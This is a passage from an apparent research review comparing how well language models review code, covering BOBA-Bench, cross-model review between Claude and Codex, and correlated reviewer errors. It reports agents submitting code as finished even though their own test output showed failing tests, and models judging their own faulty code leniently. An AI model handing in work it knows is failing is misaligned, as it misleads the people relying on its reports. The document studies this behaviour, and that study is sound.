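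It isn't surprising that a model accepts its own mistakes, because it already treated the code as finished when it submitted it. But that doesn't explain why the GPT models also judged their own correct code more leniently. A model may interpret an unclear request the same way each time, so its own solution seems right and a different one seems wrong.

It may also respond to style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two unlabelled solutions to short programming tasks. When only one solution had a docstring, a description written inside the code, Claude chose that one 84% of the time, and 76% of the time when both solutions came from other models. After the experimenters standardised the code's surface features, models no longer showed a significant preference for their own code. Choosing between two solutions is a different task from accepting or rejecting one, so style is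 only a possible explanation for the leniency in BOBA-Bench.

### Why the reviewers' own tests did not help

In 94% to 98% of reviews, the models wrote tests that ran and exercised the implementation. But Cuadron and Gupta found that the error rates in these reviews were within two points of the overall rates. Opus 5.5 wrote the most useful tests, but they failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 12.8% of pairs. GLM-5.3-Flash's tests did so in 1.8%.

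A test is only as good as the reviewer's understanding of what the code should do. Suppose a reviewer tests the shop's discount rule with orders of 50 and 150 euros. Code that wrongly withholds the discount at exactly 100 euros passes both tests. If the reviewer misreads the rule as "more than 100", it may write a test that expects full price at 100, which correct code would fail.

A smaller experiment suggests that models make both kinds of mistake. Four models wrote tests from the specification without seeing an implementation. Only 30% to 56% of these test suites passed on the developers' correct code, and some did not run at all. Between 13% and 84% of the wrong implementations failed the tests, depending on the model, but this range is imprecise because it comes from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

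The agents' own tests were no better at revealing mistakes. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Agents sometimes submitted work despite having evidence of the fault. In at least 43 of 300 failed submissions from an earlier set of runs, the agent's own test output had named a test that the submission later failed in grading, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

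In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the new feature passed all its tests but the agent had broken something that worked before. A reviewer that tests only what the latest request asks for will miss all of these failures.

One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. One request was for three decorators, annotations placed above a function, each of which could register a command by itself. The next was for a way to combine them on one function. GPT-5.6 looked for earlier behaviour to preserve and concluded that there was none, because the decorators had only just been added. It then redesigned them so that two of the three no longer worked alone. All 41 visible application tests passed, as did the hidden test for the new request, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed.

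### What one outside message adds

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much a reliable verdict would help. Whenever the code failed the hidden tests after one of the first 19 requests, the agent received a message that external verification had failed, with no details of what was wrong. The agent then had one chance to repair the code, in a new conversation, before the next request.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and the confidence interval excluded zero for seven of the ten models. The message itself helped, because starting a new conversation on the same faulty code did not alone reduce later failures in the three models tested.

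Even when every verdict was right by the benchmark's standard, about two in five chains remained incomplete. The agent still had to find the mistake and fix it without causing another. The repair rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

More specific feedback led to more repairs. In a separate comparison, Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its failures in one round after the bare message and 44.5% after a message that named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message for up to four rounds raised its repair rate to only 28.8%. GPT-6.1 showed the same pattern, repairing 12.6% after the bare message, 37.1% with the tests named and 14.4% after up to four rounds of the bare message. A review comment that correctly identifies the defect should therefore help an agent more than a rejection alone.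 But Opus 5.5 also broke a working test more often when it received the test names, in 12.0% of rounds compared with 7.2% without them.

A real reviewer would also object to correct work. To see how much harm this would do, the researchers sent the same message after a random sample of successful submissions. The table shows the results for Opus 5.5 on a subset of 100 chains.

| When the agent is told that verification failed | Chains completed | Chains in which a working test broke |
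|---|---|---|
| Never | 69 | 20 |
| After every real failure | 76 | 28 |
| After every real failure and 10% of correct submissions | 71 | 41 |
| After every real failure and 50% of correct submissions | 67 | 44 |

The drop from 76 to 71 completed chains could be due to chance, but the drop to 67 probably isn't. An agent that starts a new conversation and is told to fix working code tends to change something, and sometimes breaks the code. In another version of the experiment, GPT-5.6 and Astra stayed in the conversation where they had written the code, and such damage was much rarer. About 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds in that version left the code passing.

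The researchers did not have a model reviewer send the messages, but the review results suggest that Astra would object to 58% of correct submissions, more than the highest rate in the table, and miss 40% of the real failures. Opus 5.5 would object to only 8% of correct submissions, but it would report fewer than a quarter of the failures, losing most of the benefit.

### How much the choice of code matters

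The wrong code in this experiment was probably harder to recognise than ordinary faulty code, because agents had tested nearly all of it and presumably fixed the obvious mistakes before submitting. The results therefore don't show how well these models would find a typical bug in a first draft. They are more relevant to a team that uses one model to check work another has submitted as finished, where the remaining mistakes would be of the same kind.

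Some requests also caused trouble for many models. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failure came at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were unrelated. A reviewer may therefore misunderstand the same request that the author misunderstood. However, the experiment left out any request that its author never solved, because there was no correct solution to include in the pair.

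The projects are mostly small, with a median of 18 files and 424 lines of code when the first chain began. That probably made review easier, since Yang and colleagues found that agents miss more bugs in larger changes. All the projects are essentially in Python, so the results may differ in other languages.

In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, where the wrong patches had also passed ordinary tests, Opus 5.5 did much better, with a J of 0.47 at medium effort and 0.49 at high. Even the weakest combination of model and effort in that study, Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort, had a J of 0.16, about the same as the best reviewer in BOBA-Bench.

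Low effort can't explain the difference, because the Claude models in BOBA-Bench worked at high effort. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, since none of the verdicts changed when Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews.

It is unclear why Opus 5.5 did so much better on Django. Familiarity with the project is one possible explanation. Given only the text of an issue, Opus could reproduce, on average, 67% of the lines in the official fix that the issue did not already contain. But remembering the fix did not clearly help. Reviews in which memory seemed decisive accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews, perhaps because those patches were harder to judge.

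### Whether the hidden tests were fair

Language models, mostly versions of Claude Opus, wrote the specifications. They had access to the hidden tests and instructions to describe everything the tests required without mentioning the tests. If a specification left out a requirement, a reviewer could reasonably accept code that the benchmark counts as wrong.

Cuadron and Gupta had two models try to implement the specifications without seeing the tests, and between them the models solved 78% of those in the final benchmark. Models from three families then compared each specification with its tests, and the researchers kept only the specifications that all three judged sufficient. During this process, two of these models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, also rewrote about a quarter of the specifications. But no person has yet reviewed a sample, and a model that can see the tests may fail to detect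 that a specification is unclear without them.

A label can be debatable, and in the cleo example a reviewer could defend either verdict. A careful engineer would probably have kept the existing behaviour, but the second request did not mention using a decorator alone. Five of the ten models broke the same two tests on their first attempt, and only 12 of 24 attempts passed overall.

To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers had a model classify the 4,787 failed submissions from the first attempts. It labeled a third of them as possible benchmark faults. A second model re-examined 1,733 cases that the first had attributed to the benchmark or left unexplained, this time by running the code. It confirmed that the hidden test was too strict or contradicted the specification in 795 cases, or 17% of all failures. These labels are rough, since two model judges in an earlier check chose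 the same label only 55% of the time. Still, a third would not be unusual for a coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another collection of tasks from real projects, are broken.

The effect of wrong labels on J is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the share of "wrong" code that actually meets its specification, and let *n* be the share of "correct" code with a defect that the tests don't cover. If reviewers treat mislabelled code like other code of its true kind, then

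measured J = (1 − *m* − *n*) × true J.

If 17% of the "wrong" code is acceptable and all the "correct" labels are accurate, Opus 5.5's true J is 0.18 instead of 0.15. If a third of the "wrong" code is acceptable, its J is 0.23. If, in addition, 19% of the "correct" code is defective, as Farrag found for the short Python programs, its J would be about 0.32, which would make it a moderately useful reviewer. Astra's J would still be below 0.03, so unfair tests can't plausibly explain its result.

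## Claude and Codex reviewing each other's solutions

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the reviewer rewrite a submission, whereas reviewers in BOBA-Bench could only accept or reject it. In the July 2026 experiment, one model drafts a solution to a programming problem, and a reviewer reads the problem and the draft and returns a final program. Only the final program counts, so a review can fix a failing draft or break a working one.

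The two models were Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers call them Claude and Codex. Both worked at high reasoning effort on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from programming contests and practice sites. Each solution is a single Python file, graded with hidden tests.

Under the prompt, the reviewer must look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, then return the original program if it is correct or an improved version if it is not. The reviewer may not run the code. Each of the two models wrote solutions without review, reviewed its own drafts and reviewed the other model's drafts, for a total of six arrangements.

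| Writer | Reviewer | Problems passed | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | n/a | n/a | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| Codex | None | 83 (71.6%) | n/a | n/a | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
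| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |

Review by either model improved Codex's drafts but not Claude's. Claude's review of its own work raised the cost by 72% without changing the pass rate. Codex's review of Claude's work cost about the same and reduced the number of problems solved by ten.

### How a review can lower the pass rate

Codex wrote 33 failing drafts that a reviewer could fix, while Claude wrote 10. Claude also wrote more working drafts that a reviewer could break. Comparing the share of failing drafts fixed and the share of working drafts broken is therefore fairer than comparing raw counts.

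| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) |

If *s* is the share of drafts that already work, *F* the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes and *B* the share of working drafts that it breaks, then

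change in pass rate = (1 − *s*) × *F* − *s* × *B*.

With Claude's drafts, *s* is 0.914, so a review raises the pass rate only if *F* is more than 10.6 times *B*. With Codex's drafts, the threshold is 2.5 times. When Codex reviewed its own drafts, *F* was about nine times *B*, and the pass rate rose by 12.9 percentage points. With the same *F* and *B*, reviewing drafts as good as Claude's would lower the pass rate by 1.1 points, so a reviewer that hasn't changed can start to lower the pass rate just because the writer has improved.

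That explains much of the contrast between the two writers, but not all of the 8.6 points lost when Codex reviewed Claude. Codex fixed a smaller share of Claude's failures than of its own, probably because the problems Claude failed were harder. Each model also broke the other's working drafts roughly twice as often as its own, although the counts are small enough for chance to explain the difference.

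### A repair and a failed rewrite

One of Codex's three fixes to Claude's drafts was for a contest problem about trees (networks of points with no loops). The program must find the largest connected part in which every point has one or four links and at least one has four. The problem is named after alkanes, molecules in which each carbon atom has four bonds and each hydrogen atom has one.

Claude's draft tried to solve the problem by counting connected components. The paper does not describe the mistake in detail, but such a count could fail in the following way. A valid part with *k* four-link points has 3*k* + 2 points in total, so a program might use the size of the largest connected group of points with at least four links as *k*. If a central point has five neighbours, each with three further neighbours of its own, that group contains six points and the formula gives 20. The correct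 answer is 17, because the centre can keep only four of its five links.

Codex replaced the count with dynamic programming, a technique that solves small subproblems and combines their answers. The contest's official solution, *F*, by en_translator, works the same way. It picks any point as the root and calculates, for every other point, the largest valid piece that could hang from its parent. That piece is either the point alone, with size 1, or the point plus the three largest pieces below it. In the example, each neighbour of the centre has a piece of size 4. Joining the four largest of these to the centre gives a total of 4 × 4 + 1 = 17.

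On problem 3717, by contrast, Claude's draft passed, but Codex's rewrite failed the hidden tests. The draft tracked the median, or middle value, of a window of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list. The rewrite used heaps instead, which are data structures that give quick access to their largest or smallest item.

Heaps are a standard method for this task and are often faster, but they are easier to get wrong. A program usually keeps the lower half of the numbers in one heap and the upper half in another. When the window moves, the number that leaves it may be in the middle of a heap, so the program has to keep track of that number and ignore it. Suppose the window covers three numbers in the sequence 1, 5, 4, 2. The median of the second window, 5, 4 and 2, is 4. A program that still counts the 1 has 1 and 2 in its lower half and reports 2. Codex may have made a different mistake, but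 this kind of rewrite creates many opportunities for one.

The prompt may have encouraged such rewrites, since it includes a question about inefficiencies and an option to submit an "improved version". It has no separate step in which the reviewer decides whether to intervene. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding one, with an instruction to keep the writer's structure when in doubt.

The paper also suggests that Codex tends to start over while Claude makes small repairs, but the evidence is thin. It does not measure how much of each draft the reviewers changed. It also credits Claude with a small repair on problem 3688, but its list of cases records this as Codex reviewing itself. Codex fixed the alkane problem by changing the method completely, and Claude broke one of its own working solutions by tidying up how it handled a boundary case.

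### A fix that only removed formatting

The paper describes just one case in which Claude fixed a draft by Codex. The draft for problem 3562 failed because it contained code fences, the lines that chat programs use to set code apart from text, and Python can't read them. Claude removed the fences, and the program passed.

This improves the submission, but a short script could have done the same, so it isn't evidence of whether Claude can find a fault in Codex's reasoning. The researchers do not report how many of the 26 fixes were of this type. If 11 were, the remaining 15 fixes would still significantly outnumber the 5 breaks (*p* = 0.04, before correction for multiple comparisons), but if 12 were, the difference would no longer be significant.

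Formatting could also have affected the rest of the grid. Some of Codex's 21 fixes to its own drafts may have only removed fences. Codex may also have added fences to Claude's working programs when reviewing them, which would count as breaks. Xiang and colleagues released the raw outputs, so anyone could check.

The set-up may have held Codex back. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) reports an independent run in which GPT-5.5 scored 85.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.1%, whereas Claude led by 20 points in the review experiment. The Vals AI run included easy problems and used different software, so the scores are not directly comparable. But easy problems should raise a score, and Claude scored higher in the review experiment, which left them out.

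The choice of problems may have contributed. Xiang and colleagues kept only problems for which each of the six arrangements produced a usable program within four attempts. This rule would tend to drop problems on which a model ran out of time.

Both models could have memorised the solutions, because the problems appeared before their training data ended. The researchers rule out memorisation by saying the problems appeared later. But the alkane problem comes from a February 2025 contest, and the latest public release of LiveCodeBench stops at April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Opus 4.7. A reviewer that remembers a published solution can replace a faulty draft without finding the fault.

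### Whom to pair with whom

Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review code that Codex wrote, or having Codex review it if time and money are short. Claude's review cost about $1.40 for each additional problem solved, and Codex's about $0.95. They advise submitting Claude's code without review.

The first part is reasonable for a team that has to use Codex to write the solutions, though the doubts about formatting still apply. A team that can choose would have done better with Claude alone, which solved two more problems than the best pairing at about half the cost.

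The experiment does not settle the question in the paper's title, whether Claude should review Codex or the reverse. The two orders gave different results on 18 problems, of which Codex drafting with Claude reviewing solved 13 and the reverse solved 5. After correction for multiple comparisons, the *p*-value is 0.14, and the researchers do not claim a difference. The evidence that Codex's review harms Claude's drafts is stronger but only just significant (*p* = 0.046 after correction). With one fewer break, the *p*-value would have been above the usual threshold of 0.05.

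The advice to leave Claude's code unreviewed also depends on the reviewer being able to overwrite it, which many teams don't allow. UT Austin's course slides *Models should verify each other* include a rule that only the model that built a change may edit it. Trail of Bits' *Second Opinion* plugin lets Claude Code ask Codex or Google's Gemini to review a change. Having Claude write and another model review did badly in the experiment, but with this plugin the other model supplies a review and Claude keeps its original code.

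A reviewer that only comments can't break code directly, but it can still cause damage if the author acts on a mistaken comment. Agents in BOBA-Bench sometimes acted on such comments when told that working code had failed. The experiment with Claude and Codex didn't test a setup in which the reviewer commented and the writer decided whether to act on the comments, so it is unknown how often this would happen with them.

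The published counts show the effect of replacing the draft with the rewrite. If a team kept both versions and always picked the one that worked, Claude's drafts with Codex's review would solve 106 + 3 = 109 problems, and Codex's drafts with Claude's review would solve 83 + 26 = 109. Both orders would reach 94.0%, higher than any arrangement in the experiment. No team can choose perfectly, but running a project's tests on both versions would catch some of the rewrites that broke a working draft.

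### Was the better reviewer just the better coder?

In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang concludes from the experiment that "you always want a more capable model to review your work." He compares Codex reviewing Claude's solutions to a junior developer rewriting a principal engineer's code.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. The final pass rate depended almost entirely on which model wrote last. It was 91.4% and 89.7% when Claude reviewed, and 82.8% and 84.5% when Codex did. The drafts' pass rates had differed by 20 points, but after review by the same model they differed by less than two. Claude could have achieved nearly the same result by ignoring Codex's drafts and solving the problems itself. Xiang and colleagues also cite Olausson and colleagues, who found that repair helped most when a stronger model fixed a weaker one's code.

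Codex fits less well, because its programs passed far more often when it reviewed than when it wrote alone. A draft may have given it a useful start, or the second pass may have cleaned up its formatting. Asking each model to attempt every problem twice, the second time without seeing a draft, would have helped separate reviewing from solving.

Claude and Codex differed in more than coding ability. Claude spent 50 to 74 seconds on a review and Codex about 30, so Claude may have done better because it worked longer. A difference in strictness may also explain the result. The GPT models that Cuadron and Gupta tested were stricter than the Claude models, and a strict reviewer is likely to rewrite more programs that already work.

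These differences all point in the same direction, so an experiment with only two models can't separate their effects. The better coder was also the better reviewer, but that would happen half the time even if the two abilities were unrelated. Testing whether they are related requires many more models, including some that code equally well but differ in strictness or in the time they spend.

Claude may not have been the better coder outside this experiment. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 by 64.3% to 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests fixes to real projects, but loses by 69.4% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line. A team following Xiang's rule would choose Claude as the reviewer based on SWE-Bench Pro and Codex based on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

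## How often reviewers miss the same defects

A team that can't tell which of two models reviews better can use both and look into whatever either one reports. The second review adds less when it misses many of the same defects as the first.

Suppose one reviewer misses 40% of defects and another misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. If the second reviewer misses only defects that the first one also misses, both miss 30%, and the first reviewer adds nothing to the second. For miss rates *a* and *b*,

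- missed by both, with independent errors = *a* × *b*
- missed by both, with complete overlap = the smaller of *a* and *b*.

Reviewers can miss the same defects even if they share no particular weakness, because some defects are harder to catch than others. For example, if every reviewer misses 10% of the easier half of defects and 70% of the harder half, each misses 40% overall. Multiplying the overall rates (0.4 × 0.4) predicts that two reviewers will both miss 16% of defects, but the true figure is the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.7 × 0.7, or 25%. An overlap higher than the overall miss rates predict is therefore weak evidence that two models share a particular weakness.

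The same arithmetic applies to false rejections. If each of two reviewers rejects 10% of correct changes, a team that blocks any change that either one rejects will block between 10% and 19% of the correct ones. A second reviewer that usually makes the same decisions as the first adds few catches but also few false rejections.

In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort missed 28. If their misses were independent, they would have about 13 in common, and if they overlapped completely, 26. They had 21 in common. Rejecting a patch when either model rejects it would raise the number of catches from Opus's 29 to 34, but would also raise false rejections from 2 to between 4 and 6 of the 35 correct patches. Youden's J would be between 0.45 and 0.50, about the same as Opus's 0.47.

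In an exploratory analysis, the choice of patch explained 56% of the variation in catches, while the model and effort setting explained 5%. Disputed labels may account for some of the shared misses.

Adding more reviewers doesn't stop them from missing the same defects. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, four of the eight models each found about three quarters of the 265 security flaws. If those four missed flaws independently of one another, only about one flaw would be missed by all four, but all eight models missed the same 23.

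### The argument that similar models fail alike

Zietsman (2026) argues that a model is poorly suited to reviewing code written by a model from its own family. The two have similar architecture, training data and training rewards, so the reviewer will tend to miss the same defects the author missed. A model from another company should miss somewhat different defects. But without a specification, it still can't check whether the code does what it is supposed to do, only whether the code looks reasonable.

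He illustrates this with five functions, each of which breaks a published industry convention. Four review tools reviewed each function five times without a specification. One function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini detected the error every time, while Claude, Codex and Amazon Q never did, and Claude repeatedly described the swapped values as the official rule. None of the four detected another function's violation of a medical coding rule.

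For 19 of the 20 combinations of tool and function, the five reviews were either all right or all wrong. Repeating a review doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and changing the model helps only if the new one has it. Zietsman deliberately chose obscure bugs, and two of the four tools used Anthropic models, so the experiment can't show how often reviewers miss the same defects in practice.

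Shared failures were a problem in software before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

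*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the share was 24%. The models in this experiment wrote code rather than reviewed it, but a reviewer that misreads a requirement in the same way as the author will probably accept the author's program.

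*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models and using mostly multiple-choice questions. In one collection, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers.

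These percentages can't be used in the formulas above because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers, which is more directly relevant to code review. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

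It is unclear whether overlap grows as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, which seems to contradict the multiple-choice results. However, they counted failures on the same tests rather than identical wrong answers, and many of their models were small.

Models may also all miss some kinds of defects that people catch. Paina and colleagues compared agents' bug reports with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. The agents all reported a similar mix, with relatively more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the public interface. A second agent may therefore be a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

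### What a second model added

Song Tae-Eun tested how much a second reviewer helps in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026). According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean (ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Opus, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the items under ten conditions, three times each, making 900 sessions in all.

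In the main comparison, each reviewer worked in a new session and saw only the item, not the request that produced it. The table shows how many of the 150 planted errors the reviewers found.

| Reviews of each item | Errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Opus reviews did (95% confidence interval 7 to 22). Its advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was much smaller. On the 29 items with no failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18).

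Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and missed 94, while GPT-5.4 found 64 and missed 86. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 54 errors (94 × 86 ÷ 150), and at least one model would find the other 96. In fact, both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56 + 64 − 35) and missed 65. Adding Opus to GPT-5.4 therefore caught 21 more errors than GPT-5.4 alone, about two thirds of the 32 it would have added if their misses were independent.

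A second Opus review did worse by the same standard. It found 8 errors beyond the 56 found by the first. If the two reviews had missed errors independently, the second would have found 18 to 23 more, depending on which of the other two Opus runs was paired with the first.

Those runs found only 37 and 29 errors, so the main comparison uses Opus's best run. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Opus pairs found 30% to 43%, although these combinations reuse the same few runs. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

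The experiment's exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. The errors were planted, and a program matched findings to them by line number and keywords. A finding got credit for naming the right line even if its explanation was wrong. The keywords were Korean, but 20 of Opus's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Opus caught.

The records are incomplete too. Only transcriptions of Opus's reviews remain, not the raw output. Song excluded one run of self-reviews made in the original conversation, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory that was, so it may have had access to the answer key, though none of its findings mentioned it.

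The mix of items may matter most for code review. Opus had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 with the same prompt on the ten Python modules (40.7% against 29.8%), while GPT-5.4 was far ahead on the tutorials. The 14-point advantage may therefore be smaller for code. Song also repeated the comparison on stored verdicts from ReaLMistake, an older benchmark of errors in model answers. The mixed pair gained only 0.5 points over two same-model reviews on that benchmark, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

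### Models that approve their own mistakes

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, tested models on mistakes they had just made. Eleven models, most of them old or small by current standards, converted 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3, using three prompts. Twenty of the functions contained a trap in which a conversion that looks harmless changes the result. The most common trap was division, because `5 / 2` gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3.

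Of 660 attempts to convert these 20 functions, 262 changed the function's behaviour. In a separate call, each model then received the old function and its own conversion, and labelled them as behaving the same or differently. The call did not identify the conversion as the model's own.

The models recognised 179 of the 262 changes, or 68%. Three models accounted for 70 of the 83 they accepted. One of the three accepted all 25 of its own errors, while six other models accepted none of theirs. (A model that objected to every conversion would also have accepted none, so a perfect record here could reflect strictness.)

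The model that accepted everything sometimes stated the relevant rule before accepting the code. In one review it correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently, but then concluded that the result would stay the same because the new code used the same division operator. Unlike Claude in the aircraft example, it evidently had the knowledge it needed but failed to apply it.

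Making a mistake and overlooking it are partly separate failures. The model that made the most errors changed the code's behaviour in 65% of its attempts, but accepted none of those errors in review. Models tended to fail on the same functions, and at least eight of the eleven failed on a small group of division problems under every prompt. This matters when choosing a reviewer, because a model that would have written the same faulty conversion might still catch it in review.

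The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because no model reviewed another's conversions. Some errors were also less serious than others. The researchers counted a change from 2 to 2.0 as an error because some programs depend on the type of number. If they had compared only values, they would have counted about a third fewer errors, and some of the accepted conversions may be among that third.

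### Reading the same code again

A cheaper way to get a second review is to run the same model again. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested this on short Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All the programs had passed the visible tests, but 110 failed hidden tests, while 150 passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any of the eight reviews reported a defect serious enough to block it.

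The table compares one reading with three arrangements that cost more to run. The last two columns apply the rates to 100 programs, 10 of them defective, which is close to the share among Haiku's programs.

| Arrangement | Defective flagged | Correct flagged | Youden's J | Defects caught (of 10) | Correct programs flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 0.06 | 1.1 | 4 |
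| Eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.14 | 3.0 | 14 |
| Twenty readings by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.12 | 4.8 | 32 |
| Eight readings with an added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 0.24 | 6.1 | 33 |

If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching any given defect, eight readings would catch 1 − 0.893⁸, or 60%, of the defects. They caught half that share. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, so more readings would probably have found a few more defects and raised more false alarms.

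The twenty pooled readings were eight by GPT-5.6 Terra, eight by Haiku and four by GPT-6 Astra. Together they caught more defects than Terra's eight alone, but they also flagged more than twice as many correct programs, and J did not improve. Dong's system ran Haiku at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly identical each time, so Haiku's eight readings gave little more information than one.

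The added instruction was for Terra to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover. With it, Terra caught more defects than three pooled models did and flagged almost the same share of correct programs. A team considering a second reviewer should probably try changing the first one's instructions before paying for another model.

More readings can't supply a missing requirement. None of the twenty readings flagged 57 of the defective programs. Two models judged that in 44 of these cases the written task did not settle what the hidden tests expected. (One of the two was the AI agent that ran the study, and no person checked the ratings.)

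In a follow-up, a model that had seen the failing inputs added a rule to the task description for 32 such programs. The reviewer then diagnosed 9 of them, up from none. In the other 23 cases, the added rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five tasks, so the evidence is weak, but it fits Zietsman's point that another reviewer can't replace a specification.

Other experiments differ on the benefit of using several reviews, partly because they combine the reviews in different ways. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a model merged several reviews into one. This improved F1, mainly because the merged review caught more defects. Merging helped whether the reviews came from one model or several.

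In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a model revised its program after reading comments from one or two independent reviewers. The final pass rate was 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra comments can help only if the model revising the program uses them well.

Majority voting discards any defect that only one reviewer notices. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which studied panels of model judges outside code review, found that the best single judge outperformed the panel because the others mostly repeated one another's errors.

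### A fresh session, a different model and a better reviewer

When a team sends Claude's code to GPT in a new session, it changes three things at once. The reviewer doesn't have the conversation that produced the code, is a different model, and may also be better at reviewing.

Reviewing in a new session seems to make little difference by itself. In Song's experiment, Opus had an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a gap that chance could explain. The two kinds of review also found much the same errors. On average, both found 60% of the errors that either found, compared with 52% for two reviews in new sessions. When Opus was asked to check again in the same conversation, its F1 was 21.7%, significantly lower than in a new session.

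Nor does a new session remove a model's leniency toward its own code, as the GPT models in BOBA-Bench showed.

Changing the model changed which errors the reviews found. Opus and GPT-5.4 both found 46% of the errors that either one found. For Opus and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overlap was only 37%. But Flash's F1 was 24.0%, lower than Opus's, and a reviewer that finds few errors will have few in common with others. Adding a reviewer with low overlap is useful only if its additional findings are real defects.

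On real pull requests, the benefit of mixing models is doubtful. When Yang and colleagues merged three reviews, using different models worked no better than using GPT-5.6 Sol three times.

A second model can seem more independent of the first because it is a better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found as many of Song's planted errors in one review as Opus did in two, so a team that replaced its second Opus review with GPT-5.4 would expect to catch more errors even if the overlap between the two models' findings were ordinary. Xiang and colleagues' experiment with Claude and Codex has the same problem.

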